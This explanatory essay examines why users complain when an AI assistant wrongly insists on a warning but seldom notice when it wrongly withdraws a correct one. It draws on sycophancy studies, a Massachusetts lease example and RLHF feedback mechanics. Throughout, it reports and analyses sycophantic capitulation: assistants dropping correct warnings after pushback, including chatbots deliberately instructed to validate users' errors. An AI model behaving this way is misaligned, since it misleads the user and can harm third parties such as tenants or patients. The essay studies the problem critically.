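# Why users complain when an AI argues wrongly but miss it when an AI wrongly drops a warning

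## What it means for an AI to insist wrongly or give way wrongly

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude warn users about many things, from a drug dose that looks too high to a contract clause that breaks the law. Users often push back, with or without new evidence, and the assistant then either keeps its warning or takes it back. Either choice can be a mistake. An assistant that takes back a correct warning shows a form of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or defer to the user at the expense of accuracy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and counted 44 that deal with a model openly dropping a correct answer in favour of a user's error. The opposite mistake, keeping a wrong warning, is probably easier for users to see, and that difference may affect how companies train assistants and which versions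 they release.

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to draft a lease with a clause that lets him keep the tenant's deposit in his own bank account and return it without interest when the lease ends. The assistant drafts the lease and warns him that the clause is unlawful. The landlord replies that everyone uses it.

The warning is right if the flat is in Massachusetts. According to Furth-Matzkin's *On the Surprising Use of Unenforceable and Misleading Clauses in Consumer Contracts*, landlords there must hold the deposit in a separate, interest-bearing account and return it with interest, less lawful deductions, within 30 days of the end of the tenancy. Some other states have no such rule, so the warning is wrong if the flat is in one of them and the assistant has applied Massachusetts law by mistake.

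The landlord's reply that "everyone uses it" may well be true, but it doesn't show that the clause is valid in either place. Furth-Matzkin read 70 Massachusetts leases and found at least one unenforceable clause in 51 of them. Of the 40 that required a deposit, 32 did not fully disclose the landlord's duties in holding and returning it. So a clause can be common and still be void. Common use is hardly a reason for the assistant to reconsider, though it would have had a good reason if the landlord had said the flat was in another state.

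The warning can be right or wrong, and the assistant can keep it or drop it, which gives four outcomes:

| | The warning is right | The warning is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant holds to it | Justified persistence | Wrongful insistence |
| The assistant withdraws it or stops mentioning it | Wrongful capitulation | Justified concession |

### What each outcome leaves behind

If the flat is outside Massachusetts and the assistant still repeats that the clause is unlawful, that is wrongful insistence. The landlord wanted a lease, and he can see on his screen that he got an argument instead. He can find out that the assistant is wrong by calling a lawyer or reading his own state's statute. If he wants to complain, the button for reporting a bad answer is directly under the message that annoyed him.

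If the flat were in Massachusetts and nothing else changed, the same words would be justified persistence. They would lead to the same argument, and the landlord might be just as irritated and press the same button. The law firm Fletcher Tilton tells landlords that breaching the Massachusetts deposit rules exposes them to triple damages and the tenant's legal fees. A landlord who follows the rules never gets that bill, so it is hard for him to see what he gained.

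If the assistant gives way instead, the landlord thanks it, wherever the flat is. Outside Massachusetts, the concession is justified and his lease is valid. In Massachusetts, it is wrongful capitulation, and it leaves him with an unlawful lease that looks just as good. Any trouble comes when the tenant moves out, perhaps a year later, and asks for her interest.

She may well not ask. Furth-Matzkin also surveyed Massachusetts tenants online. Of the 131 who had looked at their lease when a problem came up, 85 said they had followed it, and 4 said they had taken or threatened legal action. Among tenants who read a defective deposit clause, 80% were then wrong about whether the landlord owed interest. These figures don't match the invented case exactly, because the 131 had problems of every kind and nobody checked whether their leases were faulty. But they suggest that a tenant is much more likely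 to stay silent than to sue. If she stays silent, she loses a little money without knowing it, and the landlord still thinks the assistant served him well.

On the day of the conversation, then, the tone of the landlord's messages reflects whether the assistant insisted or gave way, and has little to do with whether it was right. Judging whether the assistant deserved thanks requires knowledge of deposit law, which is what the landlord came to the assistant for. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, make the general point that a user who doubts a correct answer is the one "least equipped to notice" that the retraction is wrong.

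An assistant can also give way without saying so, for example by sending back a revised lease with the note about the deposit removed. Ye and colleagues class carrying on without correcting the user's error as an implicit form of sycophancy, and they found it in only 11 of their 70 papers. The assistant can also become vague and say that deposit rules vary from place to place. Aamir and Bin Adil call it abandonment when a model takes back its answer and commits to no other, and they treat this as a separate category. They warn that counting it together with outright reversals can invert the result of a comparison. In practice, the assistant has dropped the warning if the landlord no longer knows, after reading the reply, that his clause is probably unlawful.

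### Changing an answer is not the error

The share of answers that a model changes after pushback is not enough to measure these errors, because it counts wrongful capitulation and justified concession alike. A model could reduce that share to zero by never admitting a mistake. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, who rated moving from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback as the most sycophantic of 24 descriptions of AI behaviour. The survey treated the move from incorrect to correct as the opposite of sycophancy.

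Models also differ in how well they resist false assertions and accept corrections. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged models 32,270 times after they had answered questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false assertions least often, but it was also the worst at accepting corrections. Grok 4.6 gave way about as rarely and accepted corrections much more often. A user would see little difference between the two when disputing a correct answer, but would see one when disputing a wrong answer.

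Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight small open models on trivia questions, using several kinds of objection, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They counted how often pushback turned correct answers wrong and wrong answers right. In the smallest model, it turned five correct answers wrong for every wrong answer it corrected. In the largest, with 14 billion parameters, the ratio was 0.7, so pushback corrected more answers than it spoiled. Trivia is very different from deposit law, and these models are well behind the leading ones, but the result is evidence against the idea that giving way always makes an assistant's answers worse. The paper's scheme has names for a correct answer kept, a correct answer lost, a wrong answer corrected and an answer abandoned, but not for wrongful insistence, which is keeping a wrong answer.

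### Frequency, harm and visibility

An error's frequency, the harm it does and the chance that anyone learns of it are separate matters. An error can be common but harmless, or rare but very harmful, and people can miss either kind.

Researchers know most about how often models give way. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models reversed between 13% and 27.5% of their initially correct judgments when users asserted something false. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models for a verdict on everyday choices that have no right answer, then asked again in a new conversation where the user stated the opposite preference without arguing for it. The models switched sides in 5% to 56% of responses, and the more capable ones switched less. Both studies staged the disagreement, whereas Anthropic's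 *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on real conversations. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The 18% figure covers every kind of sycophancy, including excessive praise, so the rate of wrongly withdrawn warnings must be lower, though how much lower is unknown.

None of these numbers measures how many users noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that it can tell little from transcripts about how people acted on the guidance. Harm is even harder to judge from a transcript. In the lease case, some of it falls on the tenant, who was never in the conversation.

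Visibility is the chance that someone notices an error, reports it and traces it to the assistant. These separate steps have a precedent in the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) asked why so few injuries become legal disputes. A person must first see an experience as an injury (naming), then hold somebody responsible (blaming) and ask them for a remedy (claiming). Most injuries do not get past the early steps. The paper's example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers stopped taking it for granted.

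With an AI assistant it makes sense to put the tracing last, because a report can easily go to the wrong place. Suppose the Massachusetts tenant does notice the missing interest. She reports it to her landlord, or to a court. Her complaint is about him. For the error to reach the assistant's developer, the landlord would have to remember a conversation from a year ago, connect it with the claim against him, and decide to tell a software company about it. All three steps must happen, so the chances multiply. If one such error in five came to anyone's notice, one in ten of those led to a report, and half the reports found their way to the developer, the developer would hear of one error in a hundred. (The fractions are invented, but it doesn't take extreme ones to get a small result.)

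When an AI wrongly insists on something, the user hardly has to trace the mistake back to it. The landlord who catches the assistant in a mistake is using the assistant at the time.

### How feedback reaches the developer

Developers learn what users think in several ways. The simplest is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Anthropic explains that pressing either one in Claude shares the conversation with the company. In a pairwise comparison, a user or paid rater picks the better of two answers to the same request. Users also complain to support desks and in public posts. Usage figures show what people do without anyone having to ask them, such as whether they come back the next day.

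Companies use these channels to help decide what to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's A/B tests, which compare users who get a new version with users who do not. The company gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and their patterns of use.

Developers also use feedback in training. They train a second model, called a reward model, on records of human preferences until it can score a new answer roughly as people would have. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use the reward model because human raters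 could never score so many answers themselves, but its scores also fail to reflect whatever those raters tended to miss. In practice, developers combine several signals. OpenAI's include correctness and safety as well as whether users like the answers.

Ye and colleagues surveyed experts, most of whom work on sycophancy, and 88.7% agreed that RLHF or preference learning is its primary cause. This figure reflects the experts' opinions and does not measure how much RLHF contributes.

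OpenAI defends thumbs data as a training signal by saying that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". That seems fair when the assistant insists wrongly, but when it is right to persist, a thumbs-down means that the landlord did not like a correct answer. The greater problem is that when the assistant wrongly drops its warning, the landlord is pleased and doesn't give a thumbs-down.

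### The claim to test

Four probabilities make the argument more exact. Let p be the chance that the warning is right, given all the evidence the assistant has after the user objects. Let d_I be the chance that a wrongful insistence draws a complaint, and d_C the chance that a wrongful capitulation does. Let f be the chance that a justified persistence draws a complaint. A complaint here means anything that tells the developer a user is displeased, such as a thumbs-down or a lawyer's letter.

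For an invented example in which d_I and d_C are far apart, suppose an assistant insists wrongly 100 times in one month and gives way wrongly 300 times. Users complain about 30% of the wrongful insistences and 1% of the wrongful capitulations, so the developer receives 30 complaints about insistence and 3 about giving way. Judging by the complaints alone, the developer would think wrongful insistence was ten times as common as wrongful capitulation, when it is actually a third as common. If the assistant also held to 500 correct warnings that month and users complained about 10% of them, the developer would receive another 50 complaints of stubbornness and could not tell them from the other 30 without checking the law in each case.

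The claim is that if d_I is much larger than d_C, complaints push any person or system that learns from them toward favoring an assistant that gives way. This applies both to a reward model trained on ratings and to a manager choosing between two versions of an assistant, even if nobody wants a sycophantic product. Complaints about justified persistence add to this pressure, so it grows with f. The damage depends on p, because giving way does more harm when the warnings are usually right.

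The claim could be false. For one thing, d_C may not be so small. A programmer who talks an assistant out of a correct warning may see the program crash a minute later, while the conversation is still open, so he can complain much more easily than the landlord can. Developers can also learn about these errors without complaints. If a developer paid housing lawyers to read a random sample of lease conversations, they would find the withdrawn warnings even if no landlord or tenant had objected.

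## Why users notice a wrong argument and miss a dropped warning

When an assistant wrongly insists, the landlord can dispute the sentence on his screen, but when it wrongly gives way, he just has a lease without a warning in it. Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people handle missing things badly. Their work is one reason to expect a small d_C, the chance that a wrongful capitulation draws a complaint, though it is probably not the main reason.

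### Missing things are hard to learn from

Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons to peck a lighted key that sometimes carried a black dot. Pecking brought a reward only when the dot was present for some birds, and only when it was missing for the others. The dot was equally informative for both groups, but the first group learned clearly better. Animals learn more easily from the presence of a mark than from its absence, which is called the feature-positive effect. Adult humans show it too. Results with young children are mixed, and in one series of experiments most of the children given the harder version of the task made no errors.

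The effect occurs only when the things to be told apart are identical except for one feature. Two drafts of a lease, one with a note about the deposit and one without, fit that description fairly well. But the landlord's task is harder than the pigeons' because they repeatedly found out whether a peck was rewarded, while he sees only one draft and gets no result for a year.

Consumer researchers found something similar with incomplete descriptions. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992) described a camera to people using either more or fewer of its good features. People with low or moderate knowledge of cameras rated it about the same either way and were about as sure of their rating, although the shorter description left more to find out and should have made them less sure. Researchers call this omission neglect. The review *Omission Neglect in Consumer Psychology* attributes it partly to missing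 things not standing out, and partly to people judging a single item by itself, which hides what the item lacks. The landlord also has a single item to judge.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that sycophantic advice on personal conflicts was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. In the version later published in *Science*, more than 2,400 people chatted with sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots. They judged both kinds to be equally objective, according to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*. So people did not see the answers that included less of the other side as less balanced.

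*Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people are more likely to spot missing information when they are judging something near than something distant. A deposit due back in a year is distant to someone who wants to let a flat this week, so they may be less likely to notice that a warning about it is missing.

Omission neglect can't be the whole explanation, however. The people who judged the camera never saw the missing features, whereas the landlord has read the warning and can scroll up to it. Omission neglect best explains cases where the assistant sends back a revised lease without mentioning the note it removed. When the assistant retracts the warning openly, the landlord doesn't think anything is missing because, as he sees it, he disputed a claim and got a correction.

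### A concession looks like a correction

The landlord objected because he thinks the clause is valid. If the assistant then agrees with him, the obvious explanation is that he caught a mistake.

The more often the assistant gives way to users who are wrong, the less its concession should convince him. Suppose he starts out 70% sure that the clause is valid, and assumes that the assistant gives way to 90% of users who are right and 20% of users who are wrong. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the concession should make him 91% sure. But if the assistant really gives way to 90% of both groups, the concession isn't evidence either way, and he should stay at 70%. He can't learn the true rate from his own conversations, because he would have to know which of his objections were wrong.

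Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out a more general version of this problem. A person has seen some data, d₀, and holds beliefs p(h | d₀) about which hypothesis h explains it. She picks one hypothesis, h\*, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and draws the next piece of evidence, d₁, from the way the world really works. Over many rounds, her beliefs settle on the hypothesis that fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot draws d₁ from p(d | h\*) instead, which means that it offers the kind of evidence she would expect to see if she were right. She doesn't know this, so she updates in the usual way:

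p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀)

Batista and Griffiths average the result over all the hypotheses that people might pick and all the evidence they would then receive. The average belief after the conversation equals p(h | d₀), the belief before it, so the users as a group have learned nothing. But each user keeps getting evidence chosen to suit her own h\*, so she becomes surer of it. The users in this model reason logically and have no wish to be agreed with. Their only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's evidence doesn't depend on what they told it.

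To test this, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds they stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, and between rounds a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The chatbot had five versions. One had instructions to choose sequences that fitted the participant's guess, and another to choose sequences that broke it. A third used a fixed list of random even numbers. The fourth had no instructions about choosing sequences, and the fifth had instructions to make participants feel intelligent and correct.

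With the random sequences, 29.5% of participants found the rule, and confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points on a 100-point scale. With the uninstructed chatbot, only 5.9% found it, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. This was statistically equivalent to the result with the chatbot that deliberately confirmed people's guesses, where 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points. Slightly more participants found the rule with the flattering chatbot (11.8%) than with the uninstructed one. The gap may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that praise kept people from finding the rule.

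The sequences that confirmed people's guesses also obeyed the true rule, so a participant could go wrong without being told anything false. When an assistant wrongly gives in and drops a warning, it does say or imply something false. The puzzle also had low stakes, and participants earned $1.10 for it. Still, in both cases a person can leave the conversation more confident but no closer to the truth, and feel that it went well.

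Batista and Griffiths summarize similar evidence about opinions from a 2025 preprint by Rathje and colleagues. The preprint found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic afterward. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' conclusion about people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI". That phrase is strong for a study of attitudes, which often involve no fact that the chatbot could get wrong.

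### People who know better rarely object

Even if people noticed omissions and drew no false comfort from agreement, most cases where an AI wrongly backs down would probably still go unseen because of who receives the answer.

A landlord who knows Massachusetts deposit law sees that the warning is right and changes the clause without objecting, so the assistant has no occasion to drop the warning. The landlords who object to a correct warning are mostly those who don't know the law, and they can't tell whether the assistant is right to drop it. When the warning is wrong, a landlord who knows that his state has no such rule is especially likely to object, so an assistant that wrongly insists will often be arguing with someone who can tell it is wrong.

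Let k be the share of users who could judge whether a warning is right, a the chance that such a user objects, and b the chance that any other user objects. Among the users who object, the share who can judge is ka / (ka + (1 − k)b). Users who can't judge should object about equally often to right and wrong warnings, so b is the same for both. But a is low when the warning is right and high when it is wrong. Take 1,000 users for each kind of warning, with k at 30% and b at 40%, and let a be 5% for a right warning and 90% for a wrong one:

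| | The warning is right | The warning is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Objectors who can judge it | 15 | 270 |
| Objectors who cannot | 280 | 280 |
| Share of objectors who can judge it | 5% | 49% |

If the assistant gave way to everyone in the first column and held firm against everyone in the second, about one in twenty of the first group could tell that it was wrong to give way, and about half of the second could tell that it was wrong to hold firm. These numbers are made up, and the size of the gap depends on them. If users who can't judge object only 5% of the time, the shares become 30% and 89%. The gap closes only if people who know the answer object to right warnings about as readily as to wrong ones, which seems unlikely.

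A few people object to warnings they know are right, mainly to see what the assistant will do. Others object without much conviction, asking "are you sure?" out of curiosity. They can't judge the answer either, but they may look it up.

### Winning the argument ends the checking

If the assistant stands by its warning, the landlord still has an open question and probably wants to prove the assistant wrong. So he is likely to check and find out whether the warning was right.

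When the assistant drops a warning, the landlord has no claim left to look up. That is fine if the assistant was right to drop it, but the landlord reacts the same way when it was wrong. Users therefore check dropped warnings less than they check warnings the assistant stands by, and they discover the wrongly dropped ones mostly by accident.

The puzzle experiment fits this account, although Batista and Griffiths measured guesses and confidence, not whether anyone looked things up. Participants who saw contrary evidence lost confidence and found the rule far more often. Some people may instead respond to contradiction by leaving. In the random condition, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. That difference could have other explanations, but if users of real assistants behave the same way, some will leave before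 checking anything.

### The harm comes late and looks like bad luck or a bad choice

Suppose a man with kidney disease asks an assistant about a painkiller. The assistant warns him that the dose is too high for someone with his condition. He replies that he has taken it for years, the assistant withdraws the warning, and six months later his kidneys are worse.

He can explain that by his disease without suspecting the painkiller, and even if he suspects the painkiller, he has no need to suspect the assistant. If he remembers the conversation, he will remember arguing for the dose himself. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, he has named the injury but blames his illness or himself, so he has nobody to make a claim against.

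When the assistant refuses to drop a wrong warning, the harm is easier to trace. If a man with back pain gives up a safe painkiller because of the warning and his back hurts that evening, he knows he went without it on the assistant's advice.

Software is a good test of how much the delay matters, because programmers often see the damage within minutes. If delay were the main reason users miss a dropped warning, programmers should notice when an assistant goes along with their mistakes.

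### Twenty-four novices and two chatbots

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to repair two programs that train a model to sort data into two classes, such as high and low earners, and each program contained four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work on the program with a chatbot's help. They used one chatbot for the first program and another for the second, and the researchers varied the order and the pairing.

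Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate language model with access to the solutions identified the misconceptions in each question and passed them to the chatbot answering it. The only difference was that one chatbot was also instructed to be sycophantic. Both therefore had the information needed to correct the misconception, but the sycophantic one tended to validate it instead.

The researchers scored the repaired programs from 0% for the faulty original to 100% for a program with every error fixed. Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which is statistically no better than leaving the program unchanged. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both about equally. But 47.4% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot were unhelpful over-reliance, such as applying code that solved the wrong problem, compared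 with 3% with the corrective one. One student, P5, took the chatbot's agreement as a sign of being on the right track and spent several turns trying to get irrelevant code to run.

In interviews afterwards, Bo and colleagues asked the students whether they had noticed any difference between the chatbots. Seven described a difference related to sycophancy. Five described a different one, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations, and twelve had noticed nothing. The paper's headline figure, that 71% did not notice the sycophancy, combines the last two groups. The students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly.

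The students could see performance figures while they worked. They rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas and thought their program had improved more with it. But they mostly failed to connect the poor result with the sycophantic chatbot's agreeableness. P13 had done worse with that chatbot and put it down to having asked uninformed questions. P10 thought it had offered no alternatives because P10 had not asked open-ended questions. Even P21, who saw that one chatbot gave more warnings about mistakes and the other "just validated my ideas", added that "it could have been the way I prompted". Delay is therefore not the only obstacle to noticing the problem, because people can see the harm at once and still blame themselves.

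Another student, P23, told the corrective chatbot that the model was probably not overfitting (memorizing its training data instead of learning general patterns). The chatbot correctly replied that it was. P23 ignored this, still believed the chatbot was wrong at the end, and gave it a lower rating for reliability. That is a complaint about justified persistence, the kind that f measures. It is a single case, but it shows how a user can rate a chatbot as less reliable for correctly disagreeing with them.

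Twenty-four students are enough to reveal a large difference in scores, but too few to show that two sets of ratings are equal. The students were also all novices of a similar age from one university. That matters for the selection effect, because Bo and colleagues found that familiarity with the subject did not predict who noticed the sycophancy. This seems to count against the idea that people who know more would catch more, but the range of knowledge in the group was narrow, and experts might do much better. P9 thought so, saying that wrong information is easy to identify "if you are well-versed in the field".

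### The users who do notice

Some users do notice when their assistants are sycophantic. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit community r/ChatGPT, dating from the second half of 2025. They found the posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, then read closely to see how people had detected it.

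Stock praise was the easiest sign to notice. Users had learned to distrust answers that opened with words like "Perfect" or called an ordinary question phenomenal. Others tested the assistant on things they already knew. One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, proposed deliberately weak business ideas and got approval for all of them. Some users compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini, or with books and web searches. Some noticed contradictions. One had seen ChatGPT give an answer and then reverse it, on subjects from dental care to car trouble, and concluded that it was built to agree.

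That last user had noticed something very close to wrongful capitulation, so d_C is not zero. The study can't show how large it is, because a search for complaints about sycophancy finds only people who noticed it. The study also doesn't compare how often the different methods worked.

Still, users can spot flattery just by reading the answer. To spot a wrongly withdrawn warning, they have to know the subject already, consult another source, or become suspicious of the reversal. The selection effect makes it unlikely that they know the subject, and the startup founder could spot the withdrawal only because the bad ideas were deliberate. The assistant's concession makes consulting another source seem unnecessary. Suspicion is the most promising route, since the warning and its withdrawal are a few lines apart in the same conversation. But users who have just objected have an innocent explanation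 for the reversal, which is that their objection changed the assistant's mind. The reversal probably looks more suspicious when they have given the assistant no reason to change its mind, or when they manage to persuade it to agree with both sides.

Bo and colleagues' interviews suggest that people who know chatbots can be sycophantic often still miss it when it happens to them. When asked about chatbots in everyday life, twelve of the 24 students described chatbots that gave inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them. Going by the participant numbers, only four of those twelve were among the seven students who had recognized sycophancy in the experiment an hour or so earlier.

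Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the *Science* study, says in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Telling them may not be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed how people saw the chatbot but didn't make them less susceptible to its advice.

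Tone seems to matter a good deal. Three of Bo and colleagues' students linked an upbeat, agreeable manner with poor answers, and P13 said "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude". Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which agreement lowered trust in a very friendly chatbot, because it seemed inauthentic, but raised trust in a less friendly one. In the *Science* study, the chatbots seldom told people outright that they were right, and instead endorsed their position in neutral, academic-sounding language. These findings suggest that users notice flattery more readily than a withdrawn correction, particularly one in sober prose. For example, a user watching for flattery would find none in "On review, the clause is standard in residential leases".

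### How much of this is about withdrawn warnings

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots that are agreeable in general. The people who discussed personal conflicts and the students who used the sycophantic chatbot all had a chatbot that affirmed them from the start. No one in the number puzzle received a warning. Some of the Reddit posts describe reversed answers, but many complain about praise or unchallenged ideas.

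Bo and colleagues' results may make wrongful capitulation look harder to notice than it is, because a user who has seen a warning has more to go on than a student who never got one. But the study may also have made noticing easier, since the students used two chatbots within 90 minutes and then answered a question about the difference, while the landlord has only one assistant and nobody asks him about it.

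*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also compared chatbots that differed in how agreeable they were overall. Participants rated an objective persona lower on respect than the ordinary chatbot and two sycophantic ones, which fits the idea that people don't rate a chatbot lower for agreeing with them. But ratings of a whole persona can't show how people would react to a chatbot withdrawing one correct warning.

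Agreeable assistants may also do less damage than this suggests. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The AI was measurably sycophantic and gave more reasons for what people already leaned towards. Its advice still moved them away from their initial leanings on average, which most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not predicted. More sycophancy weakened the effect, but the information in the advice generally had more influence than the flattery.

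That is a valid objection to pessimistic accounts of sycophancy in general, but it applies less to withdrawn warnings. An assistant that leans towards the user's view can still mention the point that would change the user's mind, and in Schwardmann's experiment it apparently often did. An assistant that wrongly drops a warning mentions that point and then retracts it.

Researchers could test this explanation directly with a simple experiment. An assistant would give people a correct warning during a task, then drop it for half of those who objected and keep it for the rest. The researchers would ask everyone whether the assistant had made a mistake, then ask again after revealing the right answer. If the explanation is correct, people whose warning was dropped would report few mistakes at first and many more the second time, while those whose warning was kept would do the opposite.

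## How people rate an assistant that disagrees with them

In an experiment, researchers can tell people the right answer and then ask them to judge the assistant again. Ordinarily, users rate an assistant only once, based on how the conversation felt. For example, a landlord who asks about a lease clause gives a rating while still working on the lease, before anyone knows how the clause will turn out.

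If ratings fall about as much when an assistant is right to disagree as when it is wrong to, then f, the chance that users complain about justified persistence, is not much smaller than d_I, the chance that they complain about wrongful insistence.

### Four versions of one assistant

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain of Duke University, measured how well an assistant holds up under pushback and how people rate it. Naveed and Fain made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version had to open with agreement and treat pushback as a strong signal to revise its view. The strongly sycophantic version had to back down whenever a user pushed back and never say the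 user was wrong.

They first tested the versions without human participants, on a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. After each answer, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. On exam questions without pushback, all four scored between 53% and 54.4%, so the instructions barely affected the model's general knowledge.

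Then 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three policies: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, they rated on five-point scales how respectfully the assistant had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were. The table shows how much lower the objective version scored after adjusting for the topic and for people's initial opinion, confidence and familiarity with it.

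| Rating | Objective version compared with | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Default | −0.78 (−1.03 to −0.53) |
| Respect | Mildly sycophantic | −0.71 (−0.97 to −0.44) |
| Respect | Strongly sycophantic | −0.81 (−1.06 to −0.56) |
| Satisfaction | Default | −0.64 (−0.90 to −0.39) |
| Satisfaction | Mildly sycophantic | −0.47 (−0.76 to −0.18) |
| Satisfaction | Strongly sycophantic | −0.52 (−0.81 to −0.22) |
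| Trust | Default | −0.52 (−0.78 to −0.25) |

People didn't hate the objective version. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76, which is well above the middle of the scale, while the default scored 4.41. But complaints come from the unhappiest users, and a modest drop in the average can add a lot of those. Suppose satisfaction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and everyone below 2.5 presses thumbs-down. About 3% of the default's users would then complain, and about 10% of the objective version's. (The curve and the cut-off are invented, and only the two averages come from the study.)

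Another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours, then revised them using feedback from one version of the assistant. People using the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, and those using the mildly sycophantic one added 7. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups. This is some evidence that an agreeable assistant can be harmless, but the emails were easy to write and another language model graded them.

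As Naveed and Fain point out, the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures came from factual questions and the ratings from discussions of policy, so nobody rated the objective version for defending a correct fact. The policy questions have no right answers, and it is reasonable to be annoyed by an assistant that keeps arguing about a matter of opinion. The respect question was also about how the assistant had treated the person's viewpoint, so a lower score may partly reflect the disagreement itself.

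Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. The default already agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral. Its satisfaction score was also already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. A developer who followed these ratings would have a reason not to make the assistant firmer, but no reason to make it more flattering.

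### When the agreeable reply is the wrong one

The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* are closer to the landlord's situation because they had an outside verdict on who was right, which the participants didn't know.

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was 0% by design. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

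In two experiments with about 800 people each, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community's verdict. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In all three experiments, people rated the replies that supported them 0.46 to 0.90 points higher on a seven-point scale.

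People who chatted about their own conflicts also said they were more likely to use the agreeable chatbot again, by 0.61 points (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.88). They trusted it more too. They rated it 0.43 points higher on performance trust, which covers being dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, and 0.45 points higher on moral trust, which includes being truthful.

These differences are modest, and a Reddit verdict on someone's behaviour is a weaker standard than a statute on deposits. Cheng and colleagues used replies that disapproved of the user as the comparison, because they found that people often took neutral replies as affirmation. This suggests that the assistant doesn't have to praise the clause for the landlord to rate its wrongful capitulation well. He may take a revised lease without the warning as a sign that the assistant approves.

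### Choosing the better of two answers

Many ratings are pairwise comparisons instead of scores. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 such comparisons from a collection that Anthropic had gathered from crowdworkers. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy or agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

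P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters appear to give that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in comparisons that were not used to fit it.

No single feature changed the probability that people would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer. Sharma and colleagues then compared persuasive answers that confirmed a user's mistake with truthful answers that corrected it. People tended to prefer the truthful answers, but not reliably.

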